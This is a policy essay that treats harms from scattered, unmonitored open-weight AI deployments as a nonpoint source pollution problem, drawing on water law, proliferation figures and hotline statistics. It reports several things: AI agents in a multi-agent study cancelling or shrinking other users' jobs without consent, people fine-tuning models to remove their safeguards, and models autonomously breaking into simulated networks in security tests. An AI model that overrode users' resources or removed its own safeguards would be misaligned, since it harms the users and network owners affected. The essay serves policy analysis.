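# Governing harms from many small, unmonitored AI deployments as a nonpoint source pollution problem

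## What is nonpoint source pollution, and why compare scattered AI models to it?

Nonpoint source pollution comes from many scattered places at once, with no single outlet where anyone could measure it. Rain running off farmland is the standard example. *Basic Information about Nonpoint Source (NPS) Pollution*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes how runoff picks up fertiliser, pesticide, sediment and animal waste as it moves over and through the ground, and leaves them in rivers, lakes and groundwater. Some artificial intelligence (AI) models are now similarly hard to monitor because people download them, modify them and run them on their own computers, where nobody else sees what the models do.

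A river might have a factory on one bank and a thousand farm fields upstream. The factory discharges through a pipe, so an inspector can sample the discharge, compare it with a legal limit and fine the owner. The pipe is a point source, a source of harm that someone can identify and measure on its own. Each field is a nonpoint source, one of many scattered sources whose separate contributions nobody can measure at reasonable cost. The inspector can still measure the nitrate in the river below all of them. This is the ambient level, the total amount of pollution in the shared environment, whoever caused it.

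The factory and the fields both create an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. The town downstream pays to clean its drinking water, while the farmer keeps the whole gain from a larger crop. The textbook remedy is to charge polluters for the damage done by each unit of pollution, or to cap the number of units. Both approaches require measuring how much each polluter emits.

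### Three features that defeat ordinary regulation

That count fails on farmland, first because farmers' conduct is hidden. A farmer decides how much fertiliser to spread, whether to spread it before rain, and whether to leave a strip of grass along the stream. The water then runs off along the whole edge of the field and seeps down through the soil, so an inspector would have to watch every field in every storm.

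The contributions also mix, and nitrate from one farm looks the same as nitrate from the next. Even the broad type of source can be impossible to establish. Iowa's Department of Natural Resources links nearly 450 stream impairments to bacteria, according to Storm Lake Radio's *DNR Flags 700‑Plus Impaired Waterways in 2026 Draft Report*. State lawmakers proposed that the department identify which animal the bacteria came from before listing a stream as impaired, but department staff replied that the technology to do so does not exist.

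Finally, how much a farm pollutes a river depends partly on chance. A careful farmer on a steep slope in a wet year may lose more fertiliser than a careless one on flat ground in a dry year. The legal text *Nonpoint source pollution* notes that some runoff is natural and that its share shifts with season and weather. Pollution can also reach the river years late. IPM Newsroom's *Excess nutrients can lie dormant in soil for years before polluting rivers* reported in August 2026 on research showing such delays, so a bad reading today may reflect what an earlier owner did.

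A short equation shows how these difficulties combine. Let *a*ᵢ stand for what farmer *i* does, *w*ᵢ for the weather and soil on that farm, *r*ᵢ for the runoff that results, and *b* for the natural background. The ambient level *A* is then

*A* = *b* + *r*₁(*a*₁, *w*₁) + *r*₂(*a*₂, *w*₂) + … + *r*₁₀₀₀(*a*₁₀₀₀, *w*₁₀₀₀)

The regulator reads *A* off a gauge and would need to work out a thousand separate values of *a* from it. In an invented example, suppose all the fields contribute equally and one farmer halves the runoff from one field. *A* falls by at most 0.05%, while a wet spring might change it by 20%. The regulator couldn't detect the farmer's effort, or a neighbour's neglect, from the gauge.

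Regulators can still observe the pollution level in the river, how much fertiliser dealers sell, which farmers belong to the group, and the intake of the town's waterworks, so policies for runoff work on those instead. An ambient-based incentive charges or rewards each member of a group according to the ambient pollution level, not the member's own conduct. An input control is a tax, standard or ban on something used in the harmful activity, such as fertiliser. Collective liability makes members of a group answer for harm without proof of which member caused it. A best management practice is a prescribed or recommended way of working that experts expect to reduce pollution, such as the strip of grass. The town can also install a better filter at its waterworks.

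### How US law treats pipes and runoff

The US Clean Water Act of 1972 generally forbids anyone to discharge pollutants into navigable waters without a permit, but the permit requirement applies only to point sources. The Act defines a point source as any "discernible, confined and discrete conveyance", and its examples include pipes, ditches, boats and concentrated animal feeding operations (large feedlots).

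The definition of a point source excludes agricultural stormwater and the water that drains back from irrigated fields. As Judge Sanchez recounted in *P.C.F.F.A. v. Nickels*, a federal appeals case, Congress exempted irrigation drainage from the permit requirement in 1977 and left its regulation to the states. The exclusion applies even when the water comes out of a pipe. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US courts, counts water from the buried drains under many fields as exempt agricultural stormwater. An inspector could sample the outflow of a drained cornfield as well as that of a feedlot, but only the feedlot is a point source. The boundary between point and nonpoint sources is therefore partly physical and partly a choice that legislators made.

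In 1987 Congress added section 319, which a U.S. House report describes as a non-regulatory programme of grants to help states manage runoff. States set water quality standards and draw up a pollutant budget, the "total maximum daily load", for each water body that fails them. Keeping farms within that budget is harder. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Puget Sound* (2023) that EPA has no direct authority to make landowners reduce runoff. Washington State relied mainly on voluntary action, which officials there told GAO had limits. GAO had advised Congress in 2013 to reconsider the approach, but Congress had still not acted ten years later.

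The latest official figures, in EPA's *Nonpoint Source Program and Grants Guidelines for States and Territories* (2024), come from a 2016 report. Among waters that officials have assessed and for which they have identified a possible source of impairment, nonpoint sources pollute 85% of rivers and streams and 80% of lakes and reservoirs. These percentages leave out waters that nobody has assessed or whose impairment is unexplained, so they don't show that runoff pollutes 85% of all American rivers. Pipes may also pollute some of the waters counted. Other evidence also points to runoff. GAO's *Water Quality and Protection* reports that almost 70,000 water bodies are below standard and that runoff is the leading cause of pollution. EPA's *National River and Streams Assessment 2018-19 Key Findings* reports that 47% of river and stream miles were in poor biological condition, based on a survey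 of the small creatures that live on river beds. The most widespread stressors were phosphorus and nitrogen, the main nutrients in fertiliser.

### Open-weight models and their deployments

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Training a leading model is expensive, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

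An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, has weights that anyone can download, copy, modify and run. A model host is a website that stores these weights for others to download. The original is called the base model. Other people modify it, often by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning usually costs a small fraction of what the original training did. One person may fine-tune a model to draft Norwegian contracts, while another may train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A deployment is a particular installation of a model in use, and the deployer is the person or organisation that runs it.

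When a company keeps a model on its own servers and sells access, every request passes through them. The company can log what users ask, filter the answers, close an account, or withdraw the model overnight. For a regulator, the company's servers are like a factory pipe, a single point where use of the model can be monitored and controlled. The company has none of these controls over a copy on a private computer, which can run without an internet connection. If the developer finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but the old file still works for everyone who kept it.

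Not every open-weight deployment is a nonpoint source, though. A firm that downloads a model and runs it as a public website has an address and customers and can keep logs, and in that respect it resembles the feedlot. Unmonitored deployments, where no developer, host or regulator sees what the model does, are harder to govern.

Small, unmonitored AI deployments plausibly share all three features of runoff. The deployer's conduct is hidden because the prompts and outputs stay on the machine until someone sends the outputs out. Outputs from different deployments mix, and a scam message seldom carries reliable evidence of which model wrote it, let alone which copy of the model. Chance also affects the harm, since a model's wording is partly random and the damage depends on who happens to read the message and believe it.

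Kembery's (2024) Cambridge dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, gave reasons to expect more cases of this kind. Much AI governance assumes that dangerous models need enormous computing power, which would make them easier to regulate because few firms can afford the hardware, the hardware is hard to hide, and the amount of computation in a training run gives advance warning of what a model may be able to do. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses computation thresholds. Kembery argued that smaller, hidden and open-weight models weaken this approach, and cited a projection that the cost of training a model to any given level of ability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, though this might take longer if efficiency gains hit a ceiling. In water policy terms, Kembery predicted a shift from point sources, such as pipes, to nonpoint sources, such as runoff from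 fields.

The table compares the two problems part by part. The comparison is an inference, and the right-hand column shows where it may not hold.

| River | AI | Doubt about the match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Field | Deployment | A field stays where it is and has a registered owner; a deployer can move, copy or delete a deployment |
| Fertiliser | Base model | Farmers use fertiliser up and buy more; one downloaded file lasts indefinitely and costs nothing to copy |
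| Runoff | Harmful output | Runoff is a side effect of farming; some deployers intend the harm |
| River | The public affected | Nitrate adds up to one number; fraud, harassment and bad medical advice may not |
| Watershed | Jurisdiction | Water follows the slope of the land; files and messages cross borders |

### Earlier comparisons with pollution

The doubt about intent has come up before in cybersecurity. In *Regulating Cyber-Security*, Sales (2013) argued that lawyers should treat poor computer security as they treat pollution, as an externality. In one example, an attack on a firm would cost the firm $1 million and outsiders $10 million. Society would benefit from spending up to $11 million to prevent the attack, but the firm has reason to spend only up to $1 million. Sales conceded in a footnote that pollution is a by-product of useful activity while a cyberattack is malicious. He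 answered that an intrusion is also a by-product of useful activity, because it results from connecting a computer to the internet, which benefits everyone on the network.

That answer treats the firm that left its system open as the polluter, instead of the attacker. A similar approach to AI would shift attention from the swindler to whoever released the base model or ran it without safeguards. However, Sales's polluters are banks, power companies and other firms that a regulator can find and inspect. Private AI deployments create a similar externality, but regulators don't have the same ability to find the polluter.

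Economists have applied the idea to online content, with a measured total at the centre. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, built a mathematical model of content producers, consumers and one dominant platform. In it, AI substitutes easily for human labour in low-quality content but not in high-quality content, so cheaper AI tilts production towards the low-quality kind. They then defined an Information Pollution Index (IPI), which combines the share of attention that goes to low-quality content with measures of lost welfare, declining trust and the lag of detection tools behind generation tools. They proposed a tax on low-quality content whose rate follows the index:

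τₜ = τₜ₋₁ + η × (IPIₜ₋₁ − IPI target) / IPI target

Here τ is the tax rate in a given period, and η sets how much it changes when the index differs from its target. If the index is 10% above its target, the rate rises by a tenth of η. In a simulation with 100 producers and 300 consumers, a stand-in for the tax lowered the pollution measure from 0.774 to 0.663 and raised welfare by less than 1%. These results depend on parameters that Zhang and Zhang chose and are not estimates for any real platform.

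The design is only partly an ambient-based incentive. The rate depends on the total, but each producer still pays on its own output, which somebody must count. A platform that carries all the content could count it, but content from models on private machines doesn't all pass through one platform. A charge based on the total alone, which the economist Kathleen Segerson proposed for runoff in 1988, would not require counting each producer's output.

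*Why Cumulative Environmental Problems Are Difficult and Implications for Law* (Nelson, 2025) describes problems that build up slowly from many different actors and activities, have unpredictable effects, and fall under several legal regimes that each look at one issue. Monitoring many small activities can cost more than monitoring a few large ones, and people resist it because each activity seems negligible. Slow damage also escapes notice because each generation takes the conditions it grew up with as normal. Nelson gives law four tasks: define what it is protecting, gather information, keep the total impact within an acceptable range, and coordinate the many bodies involved. Nelson was writing about the environment. For AI, even the first task looks difficult, because a river can have a nitrate limit, but it is unclear what level of machine-written fraud would be acceptable.

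A recent essay, *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, compares AI with toxic substances, mainly PFAS, the long-lasting synthetic chemicals that spread into packaging, clothing and drinking water before the public learned of their dangers. It also cites the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's comparison of AI with asbestos and the documentary maker Arthur Jones's comparison with the herbicide Roundup. The essay argues that some AI harms will build up at low doses, and that nobody will be able to say which individuals they have hurt. One of its examples is an automated ranking system that places certain job candidates slightly lower each time. It recommends that regulators separate the scientific question of how large a risk is from the political question of how much risk to accept.

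PFAS manufacturers are known but their individual victims are hard to identify, whereas a town on a polluted river knows it is a victim but cannot tell which farm to blame. With unmonitored AI deployments, both the victims and the source of the harm could be hard to identify. The essay also notes two limits to its comparison. Small changes to a model can alter how safe it is, whereas the list of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite, and restricting systems that produce text raises questions of free expression that restricting industrial chemicals does not. The first limit is especially a problem for open-weight models because they can be fine-tuned, so a regulator who has tested the base model may know little about the versions in use.

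None of these works tries the instruments of runoff policy on open-weight models that people run on their own machines.

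## What harm do small AI deployments do, and does it add up?

Runoff policies target total nitrate because it adds up across farms. Ten kilograms from one farm and ten from another put twenty in the river. Spam from AI models on private machines adds up in much the same way, but one machine among thousands can be solely responsible for a break-in at a hospital's network. Evidence on how many models exist is much better than evidence on how many people run them or what damage results.

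### How many models and deployments there are

Hugging Face, the main host for open models, held more than three million public models at the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the company's latest report. The number rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of the year, or about 2,500 a day, according to the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Many of these are modified versions of a few base models. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's summer count of 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 derived from Google's. People were adding 180 to 210 Qwen versions a day, and by the end of November there were more than 170,000.

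These figures count entries on one website. An entry may be a fine-tuned model with new behaviour, or an old model compressed or converted for a different chip. Versions that people keep private don't appear. In August, Alibaba put the number of Qwen derivatives at more than 300,000 (Fortune, 2026), about twice Hugging Face's count for that month.

Of the models on the site in the summer, 1.5%, or roughly 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, while 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%.

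However, download counts don't show how many models are deployed. Friedman points out in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that they record file retrievals. An automated system that fetches the same file every time it restarts may add thousands to the count, while someone who downloads a model once and copies it to a hundred computers adds one. The top model in Friedman's July 2026 ranking, with 255.4 million downloads, converts sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare them, and would be of little use to a scammer.

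Some deployments are public. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) found that 57,414 of about 2.56 million models on Hugging Face, or 2.24%, had a link to at least one public application on the site. The other models may sit unused or run every day on private servers, and the site's links don't show which. Researchers can also scan the internet for AI servers whose owners have left them open to strangers. Such a scan gives a minimum because it misses every machine behind a firewall, and it counts servers rather than the people responsible for them.

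### How far open models trail the best closed ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, then matched each open model with a closed one that had performed about as well and measured the time between their release dates. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Measures of general ability give similar figures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of task that models can finish, and the Hugging Face report found two to five months on some benchmarks.

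All of these compare the best open model with the best closed one, and the best open models are enormous. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. So the models most people download are weak, and the open models close behind those of the leading companies need a rack of specialised hardware. Better compression and cheaper training may narrow the gap between the two, as the cost projection Kembery cited suggests.

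### What harm people have documented

The clearest evidence concerns images. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. It cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet, and research by Hawkins and colleagues. The finding ranks the tools that offenders use but doesn't give the number of images or victims.

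Casper and colleagues also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that researchers have found variants made for malicious tasks. Here too, the number of models is weak evidence of how people use them. One person may use a model without safeguards to write violent fiction, another to test a company's security with its permission, and another to write threats.

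The best general summary of fraud and sexual deepfakes (fake intimate images of real people) is the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that people use AI to produce content for scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent. They say it is well documented that these harms occur, but systematic data on how common and severe they are is limited. Their conclusion covers all AI systems, so it doesn't show what share of these harms comes from open-weight models on private machines.

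Evidence of misuse probably also comes disproportionately from closed models. Bengio and colleagues draw on AI companies' own security analyses to find that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. Companies can study misuse on their own servers, but nobody has comparable records for models run on private computers.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) wrote in *Beyond the Binary* that, as of July 2025, the world had not seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They warned against treating this as evidence of safety, because the models were improving quickly.

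Unlike nitrate pollution, most of the documented harms can be serious even when they come from one small deployment. The nitrate from a single field may hurt nobody, because the river dilutes it and harm begins only when many fields contribute. But a single sexual deepfake can do lasting damage to the person it depicts. These harms still add up across victims, in the sense that more deepfakes hurt more people.

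### Sums, thresholds and single contributors

In *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management*, Segerson (2022) reviews policies that reward or punish people for the performance of their group. She sets out several ways in which individual acts can combine into one outcome. Suppose there are *n* deployments, and let *h*₁ to *h*ₙ stand for what each contributes to the harm. Her main forms, extended from two members to *n*, are then:

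- Sum: *H* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ
- Threshold: *H* = max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ − *T*)
- Single largest contributor: *H* = max(*h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*ₙ)

In the sum form, every contribution counts equally. Segerson gives a variant that first applies a separate function to each person's act, which suits farms that differ in slope and distance from the river. In the threshold form, harm begins only when the total exceeds a limit *T*, as with a lake that can absorb a certain amount of phosphorus without damage.

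Economists have two names for the third form, in which the outcome depends on one member. In a "weakest-link" problem, the smallest contribution decides the outcome, as when a dyke protects a town only up to the height of its lowest stretch. In a "best-shot" problem, the largest contribution decides it, as when ten laboratories look for a vaccine and the public needs only one to succeed. A cyberattack is a weakest-link problem if one measures the care each deployer takes, because the least careful deployer determines whether an attack happens. It can also be seen as a best-shot problem in which deployers contribute harm, and the most harmful one determines how bad the attack is.

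The harm from spam grows roughly in proportion to the number of messages, because each one wastes a little of somebody's time. Other harms can rise sharply once volume passes a threshold. For example, a police unit that could examine 1,000 reports of abuse imagery a week would keep up with 900. If it received 1,100, it would leave 100 unread every week, and one of those might concern a real child in danger. Synthetic images that add 200 reports could therefore do much more harm when a unit is near capacity than when it has time to spare.

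Publishing a harmful model combines two of the forms. One skilled person does the fine-tuning, so the best contributor determines what the model can do. Thousands of others may then download it, and the harm from their separate uses adds up. This is one reason to look at model hosts, where a few files account for nearly all downloads.

The table classifies the main harms. The classification is an inference from Segerson's forms and has no source that applies them to AI.

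| Harm | How individual acts combine | Usual motive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spam and bulk fraud | Sum, with a threshold where filters or fraud teams reach capacity | Deliberate |
| Bad medical, legal or financial advice | Sum | Careless |
| Sexual deepfakes and synthetic abuse imagery | Sum of separate, serious injuries, with a threshold for investigators | Deliberate |
| Release of a model without safeguards | Best contributor sets the ability; uses then add up | Mixed |
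| Serious attack on a network | Single largest contributor | Mostly deliberate |
| Help with a biological or chemical weapon | Single largest contributor | Deliberate |
| Crowding and conflict between AI agents | Interaction, so no single agent's share exists | Careless or nobody's fault |

A hypothetical example shows why the distribution of harm matters for policy. In one country, 10,000 deployments each cause 1 unit of harm. In another, one deployment causes 10,000 units and the other 9,999 cause none. Each government then runs a campaign for better practice that eliminates 90% of careless use. If the harm in the first country comes from carelessness, it falls to 1,000 units. In the second country, the campaign may not reduce harm at all, because the one harmful deployer is probably not careless and has no wish to improve.

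Suppose instead that each government could shut down 90% of deployments at random. Average harm would be 1,000 units in both countries. The first country would suffer almost exactly that amount every time, while the second would have a 90% chance of no harm and a 10% chance of the full 10,000 units. A government that fears disaster more than steady losses would see these outcomes as very different.

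The way harms combine also affects each deployer's incentives. If harms add up, a deployer who causes one unit less harm reduces the total by one unit, but if the largest contributor alone determines the outcome, improvement by anyone else changes nothing. Segerson notes that the usual calculation of an efficient outcome assumes that the result changes smoothly with each person's action, and that weakest-link and best-shot outcomes don't.

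### Careless and deliberate harm

Hardly any farmer wants nitrate in the river. Fertiliser that washes away is money lost, and farmers would generally prevent the loss if it cost them nothing. Runoff policy relies on this willingness and is meant to make prevention cheaper or pollution more expensive.

Some AI harm fits that description. A small law firm might fine-tune a model on its old contracts and start relying on citations the model invented. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that well-meaning users can also weaken a model's safety training through fine-tuning without noticing, and that standard tests often miss the change. Casper and colleagues list harmless-looking fine-tuning among the modifications that can bring out harmful behaviour. Like a farmer who ploughs in the wrong direction, the deployer in such cases would probably welcome a warning, a better tool or a free test.

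Unlike the law firm, a swindler profits from the victim's loss, so a safer model has no appeal even when it is free. A voluntary programme would therefore attract the law firm without reducing the fraud. Swindlers also try to avoid being counted, so a charge on a registered group would fall only on the people who had registered.

Motives can differ along the chain from developer to user. Casper and colleagues describe open-weight models as the product of many stages of modification and redistribution, often in several countries, which makes it hard to decide who is accountable. A developer may release a base model for research, a hobbyist may remove its refusals out of irritation, and a third person may use the result for blackmail. Only the third person intends the harm, but a policy aimed at carelessness could still apply to the first two, as Sales's approach to cybersecurity would.

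### Harm that appears only when agents interact

In every form of harm so far, an observer who saw everything could measure each deployment's contribution. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, can also produce a bad result together even when each behaves reasonably on its own.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios with up to five models. In each scenario, several users with different goals shared one resource, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. The researchers compared a team of agents, one per user, with a single agent that coordinated for everyone. They chose tasks that each model could do alone, so that differences would reflect coordination.

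In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent that submitted jobs overnight, and the shared budget was too small for all the jobs. Agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value when they ran on Claude Opus 5 and 12% on Claude Sonnet 5. Without messages, they achieved 7% and 2%, respectively, while a single coordinator achieved 64% and 32%. Many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted dropped from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents based on some other models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode.

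In the clinic scenarios, which resemble a public service, urgent patients' agents asked for appointments on a full calendar, which meant moving routine patients and rebooking them. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents succeeded in 56.9% of cases, against 92.6% for the coordinator. Specific rules about booking urgent patients the same day and acting on information from relatives raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3% across all the clinic scenarios, above their coordinator's 84.3%.

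Identical agents can also fail by making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents running on the same model each chose between a resource with room for six jobs and another with room for two. In all 24 trials in which they shared a record of an earlier success, all nine chose the larger one, so only six jobs finished when eight could have.

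These experiments are simulations, and the harm in them is waste or delay rather than injury to the public. The agents in *Worse Together* also ran mostly on closed models. Still, the experiments weaken the assumption that a regulator can judge a deployment by testing it alone. They also suggest a remedy that doesn't require access to anyone's private machine, because the owner of a shared platform, such as the clinic with its calendar, can build checks into it. Paliskara and colleagues reduced one of the failures with a platform check that made each agent read the others' messages before committing.

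A shared base model creates a similar problem even when the agents never meet. Suppose the harm from each of 10,000 deployments varies by about 1 unit around its average. If the variations are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total varies by about 100 units (the square root of 10,000). If all the deployments inherit a flaw from the base model and go wrong together, the total varies by about 10,000 units. The second case deserves attention because more than 170,000 versions of Qwen exist, although nobody knows how many share any particular flaw.

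### How much harm one deployment could do

AISI's latest results suggest how much harm a single deployment could do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted way in. Two closed models from OpenAI broke into it without human help in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs.

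The model began with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain control of the research division's computers. It formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built its own tools. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). A swindler would need to commit 11,000 frauds of $1,000 each to match the $11 million attack in Sales's example.

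AISI's test was easier than a real attack. AISI disabled the models' safeguards, and no human or AI defenders responded to alarms. One Windows security feature was off, the network was small, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Real networks are also messier, which could help or hinder an attacker. The test shows that the models could break into one well-designed network, but it doesn't estimate damage.

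As far as published tests show, open models can't yet do this, but one has completed an easier test that a closed model completed first. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, became the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small and weakly defended network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. By July Kimi K3, an open model, had completed it too. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that Kimi K3 succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, and Moonshot released the model's weights afterwards.

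If the lag of four to seven months also applied to the harder network, an open model would break into it between about April and July 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI cautioned that its measured lag doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability. Kimi K3 was much further behind on the hardest work. In a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models achieved it on 20 flaws on average.

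The same concern applies to weapons, though the evidence is less direct. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A user could remove such safeguards from an open-weight model.

The first open models with these abilities will probably be at least as large as Kimi K3. An attacker would then have to own or rent powerful hardware, and if they rented it, the cloud company could try to identify them. This may make the most dangerous deployments easier to find than the weak ones, at least until smaller models gain the same abilities.

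### What open models add

Defenders of open release reply that much of this harm would happen anyway. Swindlers wrote convincing letters long before AI, and image editors could already put a person's face on another body. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that users can trick closed models as well as open ones into harmful behaviour. On this view, a regulator should consider marginal risk, which is the harm with open models minus the harm that would occur without them. If a swindler sends 1,000 messages a day with an open model and would have sent 950 without it, the marginal harm is 50 messages a day.

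The reply is strong for ordinary fraud. A scam email often looks like a business letter, so a closed model may write it without any sign of misuse, and the sender loses little by having to use one. The reply is weaker for synthetic abuse imagery, because an offender who runs a model privately escapes the filters and account bans of a closed service. Open models are prominent among offenders' tools, which is consistent with this but doesn't show how many images offenders would have made by other means.

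For cyberattacks, how much harm open models add depends on timing. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed systems to find and repair weaknesses. If defenders repair most of them, an open model that arrives six months later adds little harm, but organisations that repair nothing get no benefit from the delay. Low prices may add to the risk. A long attack run of 100 million tokens (the word fragments companies use to measure AI use) cost AISI about $85 on Claude Opus 4.6. At advertised prices, the estimated cost was $46 on the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far.

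A fair account would also subtract the harm that open models prevent and count their benefits. AISI mentions that users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and that some safety research needs access to the weights. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. Fertiliser also has benefits, which is why governments try to limit runoff without banning fertiliser.

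Marginal risk is harder to use when there are many releases. Once nine open models can write malware, a tenth adds almost no risk. Any of the ten developers could truthfully say this about its own model, as long as the other nine remained available. The thousand farmers upstream of the town are in the same position. A regulator who assessed each release only against the models already available could approve all of them without ever counting their combined harm.

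## Can total harm be measured without watching each deployment?

A water agency can tell whether a thousand farms are polluting less without inspecting any of them. It needs a gauge at the river's outlet, a baseline adjusted for rainfall, and a model of how runoff from each field reaches the gauge. For AI, several organisations publish counts of reported harms that could serve as rough gauges, but hardly anyone adjusts them for changes in reporting. Methods for tracing an output to its source also often fail once someone modifies the AI model.

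The agency calculates how much nitrate the river carries by multiplying the concentration at the gauge by the flow of water. At 5 milligrams a litre and 10 cubic metres a second, the river carries about 4,300 kilograms a day. Rain raises that figure whatever farmers do, so the agency compares it with what the same weather would have produced before the policy began. Suppose the river used to carry 100 tonnes in a year with 800 millimetres of rain, and 10 tonnes more for each extra 100 millimetres. In a year with 1,000 millimetres, the agency would expect 120 tonnes. A reading of 114 is 14% above the old average but 5% below the expected figure, so the farmers have probably reduced their pollution. Florida uses a rainfall-adjusted baseline for phosphorus from farms near the Everglades. The agency then uses a model based on slope, soil and distance to estimate how much of the nitrate lost from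 a given field reaches the gauge.

For AI, the equivalent of a water pollution gauge would be a count of harmful items at a place where they surface, such as a hotline or a music service. Reporting effort can change this count, much as rainfall can change a pollution reading. A new law, a new scanning tool or a larger team of analysts can raise the count while the harm stays the same. To link the count to its sources, a regulator would have to work out which AI model produced each item.

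### Child-protection hotlines

The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which receives technology companies' reports of suspected child sexual abuse material. Reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. If the number of reports is used as a measure of this harm, the harm increased 22-fold from 2024 to 2025.

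Most of the increase came from Amazon's AI division, not from AI-generated images. The division sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning its training data. Amazon and all its subsidiaries had sent 64,195 reports of every kind in 2024, according to The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026). The reporting form has a single box marked "Generative AI". The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn explained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick it for an AI-made image, a typed request for one, or an old photograph in a training set. Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Its software had matched files against known abuse images, using a deliberately loose threshold that produced many false alarms. Amazon sent 380,000 of the 485,000 reports in the first half of 2025, but for six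 months journalists and lawmakers took the total as evidence of a surge in AI-made imagery.

Without Amazon, about 400,000 reports remain for 2025. More than 182,000 of them involved people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Another 133,000 mentioned AI but lacked enough detail to show how it was used. In November 2026, IBTimes UK based the headline of *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) on a study by Childlight, a child-safety research institute. A rise from 4,700 reports to 400,000 gives the same percentage, so the headline probably includes the 133,000 unclear reports. Childlight warned in the study that limited data obscure the scale of abuse.

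The count also depends on who labels the files and what the law requires companies to report. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent files had marked just over 11,000. In 2025, reports of online enticement rose 158% and reports of child sex trafficking rose 323%. NCMEC links both increases to a 2024 law that required companies to report such cases. Five companies sent more than 75% of all reports, so a change in one company's practice can move the national total.

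The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) recorded a much smaller rise for the same year. *Infinite violations: AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery, report finds* (Desmarais, 2026) put the increase in AI imagery at 14%. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports 4,586 AI-generated images in 2025, about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF identified. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 AI-generated images and videos. A regulator could therefore have quoted either a 14% rise or a 22-fold one, each from a respected hotline.

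The IWF's 17 analysts search for material as well as answering public reports, so their count depends on where and how long they look. The IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains that changing a single pixel makes a file count as a different image, so one offender can add many images by lightly editing a few. Analysts used to recognise AI images partly by their polished look, but the IWF found in 2025 that this no longer worked, because many now resemble grainy, badly lit photographs. If analysts miss more AI images each year, the count will increasingly understate the total.

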